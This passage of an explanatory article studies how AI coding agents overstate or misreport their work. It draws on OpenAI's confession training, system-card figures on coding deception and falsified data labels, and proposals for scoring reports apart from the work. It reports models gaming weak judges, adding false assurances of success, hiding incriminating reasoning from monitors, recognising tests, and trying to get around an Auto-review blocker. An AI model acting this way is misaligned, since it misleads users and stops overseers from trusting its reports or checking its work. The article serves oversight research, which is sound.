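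OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks meant to provoke bad behavior. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. This appears to be a share of all answers, so it doesn't show what share of violations went unconfessed. That share would be about 9 percent if the model broke instructions in half of its answers, and 44 percent if it broke them in a tenth.

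In a more encouraging experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions of the model it was training. The trained model learned to exploit this judge in its answers, so their apparent accuracy rose while their true accuracy fell. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it confessed to nearly all its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that the judge will accept.

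That may change with more training, since OpenAI describes the work as a small proof of concept. Most of the missed violations occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. Confessions therefore seem better at catching overclaims that training has rewarded than at catching plain errors. They also leave the original answer unchanged, so a coding agent's final message could still mislead anyone who doesn't read the confession.

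### What the companies measure

AI companies describe each major model's tests and risks in a system card. Anthropic's cards include its scores for false completion claims. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test for "coding deception", which covers misleading statements in final responses about completed actions, verification, access to tools or work still running in the background. It compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

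| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading final responses in coding tasks, relative to Astra | 4 | 1 |
| Failure to mention an unavailable search tool, relative to Astra | 10 | 1 |
| Simulated Codex tasks with a less severe flag for misaligned behavior | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Simulated Codex tasks with a severe flag | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Falsified data labels in a test by Apollo Research | 36 of 100 runs | 17 of 10,000 runs |

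OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty, so the rates of dishonesty on them don't apply to ordinary use. The simulation is more realistic. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' Codex sessions, had each model write a new final turn, and used a language model to imitate the tools. The less severe flags, which include overclaiming success and other problems, fell by only 30 percent. As with GPT-5, the improvement was largest in tests built to catch a particular behavior.

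Some of the drop in the simulation may come from how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI's monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra's is less likely to contain incriminating information. Astra showed signs of recognizing a test in 9.6 percent of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The severe flags still fell by about 57 percent when OpenAI left out tasks where either model showed such signs. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, saw such signs more often in its own tests and didn't treat the low rates of misbehavior as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

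Greenblatt found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 less reliable than he would have expected from their system cards. He attributes this partly to his unusual tasks and partly to Anthropic fitting its models to its own measures. He also notes that agents misbehave most on tasks near the limit of their abilities. A fixed test gets easier as models improve, so it can show fewer overclaims even if new models misreport work near their own limits just as often. In April 2026, he gave a roughly 70 percent chance that the problems he described would shrink greatly within a year on comparably difficult tasks. He expected similar behavior to persist where even experts struggle to check the work.

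### Scoring the report separately from the work

Confessions add an honest account alongside the usual report. A company could also train the report itself by scoring it separately from the work. An agent that accurately reported an unfinished task would then get a low score for the work and a high score for the report.

One way to build such a score is to compare several reports of the same work. Suppose the agent working on the online shop added an expiry check to the basket page and ran the basket tests, which covered expired codes and passed. It did not change the checkout page or run the full test suite. A reader needs to know all four of these facts.

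| Report | Text | Claims that are supported | Needed facts stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated | "The basket and checkout pages now reject expired codes. The basket tests and the full suite pass." | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Faithful | "The basket page now rejects expired codes, and the basket tests pass. I did not change checkout or run the full suite." | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Over-hedged | "I edited the basket page. Something may still be wrong, so please check everything." | 1 of 1 | 0 of 4 |

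Every row has the same code and so the same score for the work, which means any difference in reward must come from the report. The table includes the over-hedged version because a grader that penalized only false claims would rate it as highly as the faithful one. A model trained with that grader could learn to write reports that contain no false claims but tell the user nothing. Yang and colleagues write that a useful correction has to preserve genuine progress while fixing the inaccurate account.

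Deciding which facts a reader needs is the hard part. The grader must also see the execution record, because the overstated report reads well by itself. Even that may not be enough. OverclaimBench points out that a grader can inspect the whole session and still return a single score, in which case good code could outweigh a false sentence about the tests.

### Training against an imperfect detector

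People can't label every report in a large training run, so a company would probably use an automatic detector to score them. FaithDetector missed about 13 percent of overclaims in its test, and at that rate it would catch about 87 out of 100. Training might eliminate those 87 and leave 13, which would be a large improvement. Training might instead teach the model to phrase all 100 in ways the detector misses. The detector would find no overclaims in either case.

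Yang and colleagues cite a similar failure in Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that simulates an agent's environment by predicting what the agent's tools will return. The model learned to add assurances of success to the predicted output, which raised its scores from an LLM judge without making the predictions more accurate. Coding agents could learn to do the same in their reports, especially since Advani found that confident language could sway judges.

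How easily this happens depends on the judge. Yang and colleagues also describe a test in which persuasive answers with no information about the task won less than 1 percent of comparisons, although more structured attacks did better. OpenAI's confession experiment is another counterexample. The confessions became more honest even though the model could have fooled the judge.

A company can guard against evasion by keeping some checks out of training. For example, after Astra's training had ended, OpenAI built a test of whether agents try to get around refusals from Auto-review, a second model that can block an agent's commands in Codex. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5 percent of runs, and Astra never did. For work reports, the separate check could be a set of reports that people have labeled by hand. If the training detector and the hand labels show the same drop in overclaims, the reports have probably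 improved. If only the detector's count falls, the model has probably learned to evade it.

A separate check can also lose its independence even if it is never used as a reward, because a company that repeats its training until the check gives a good result is selecting models that pass it. Models that learn to evade one judge may also evade another. Greenblatt had the impression that separate AI reviewers were less accurate about a project when the agents working on it had already been using reviews to guide their work. A check based on different evidence, such as running the software or comparing commit IDs, would therefore be safer than a second language model that reads the same report.
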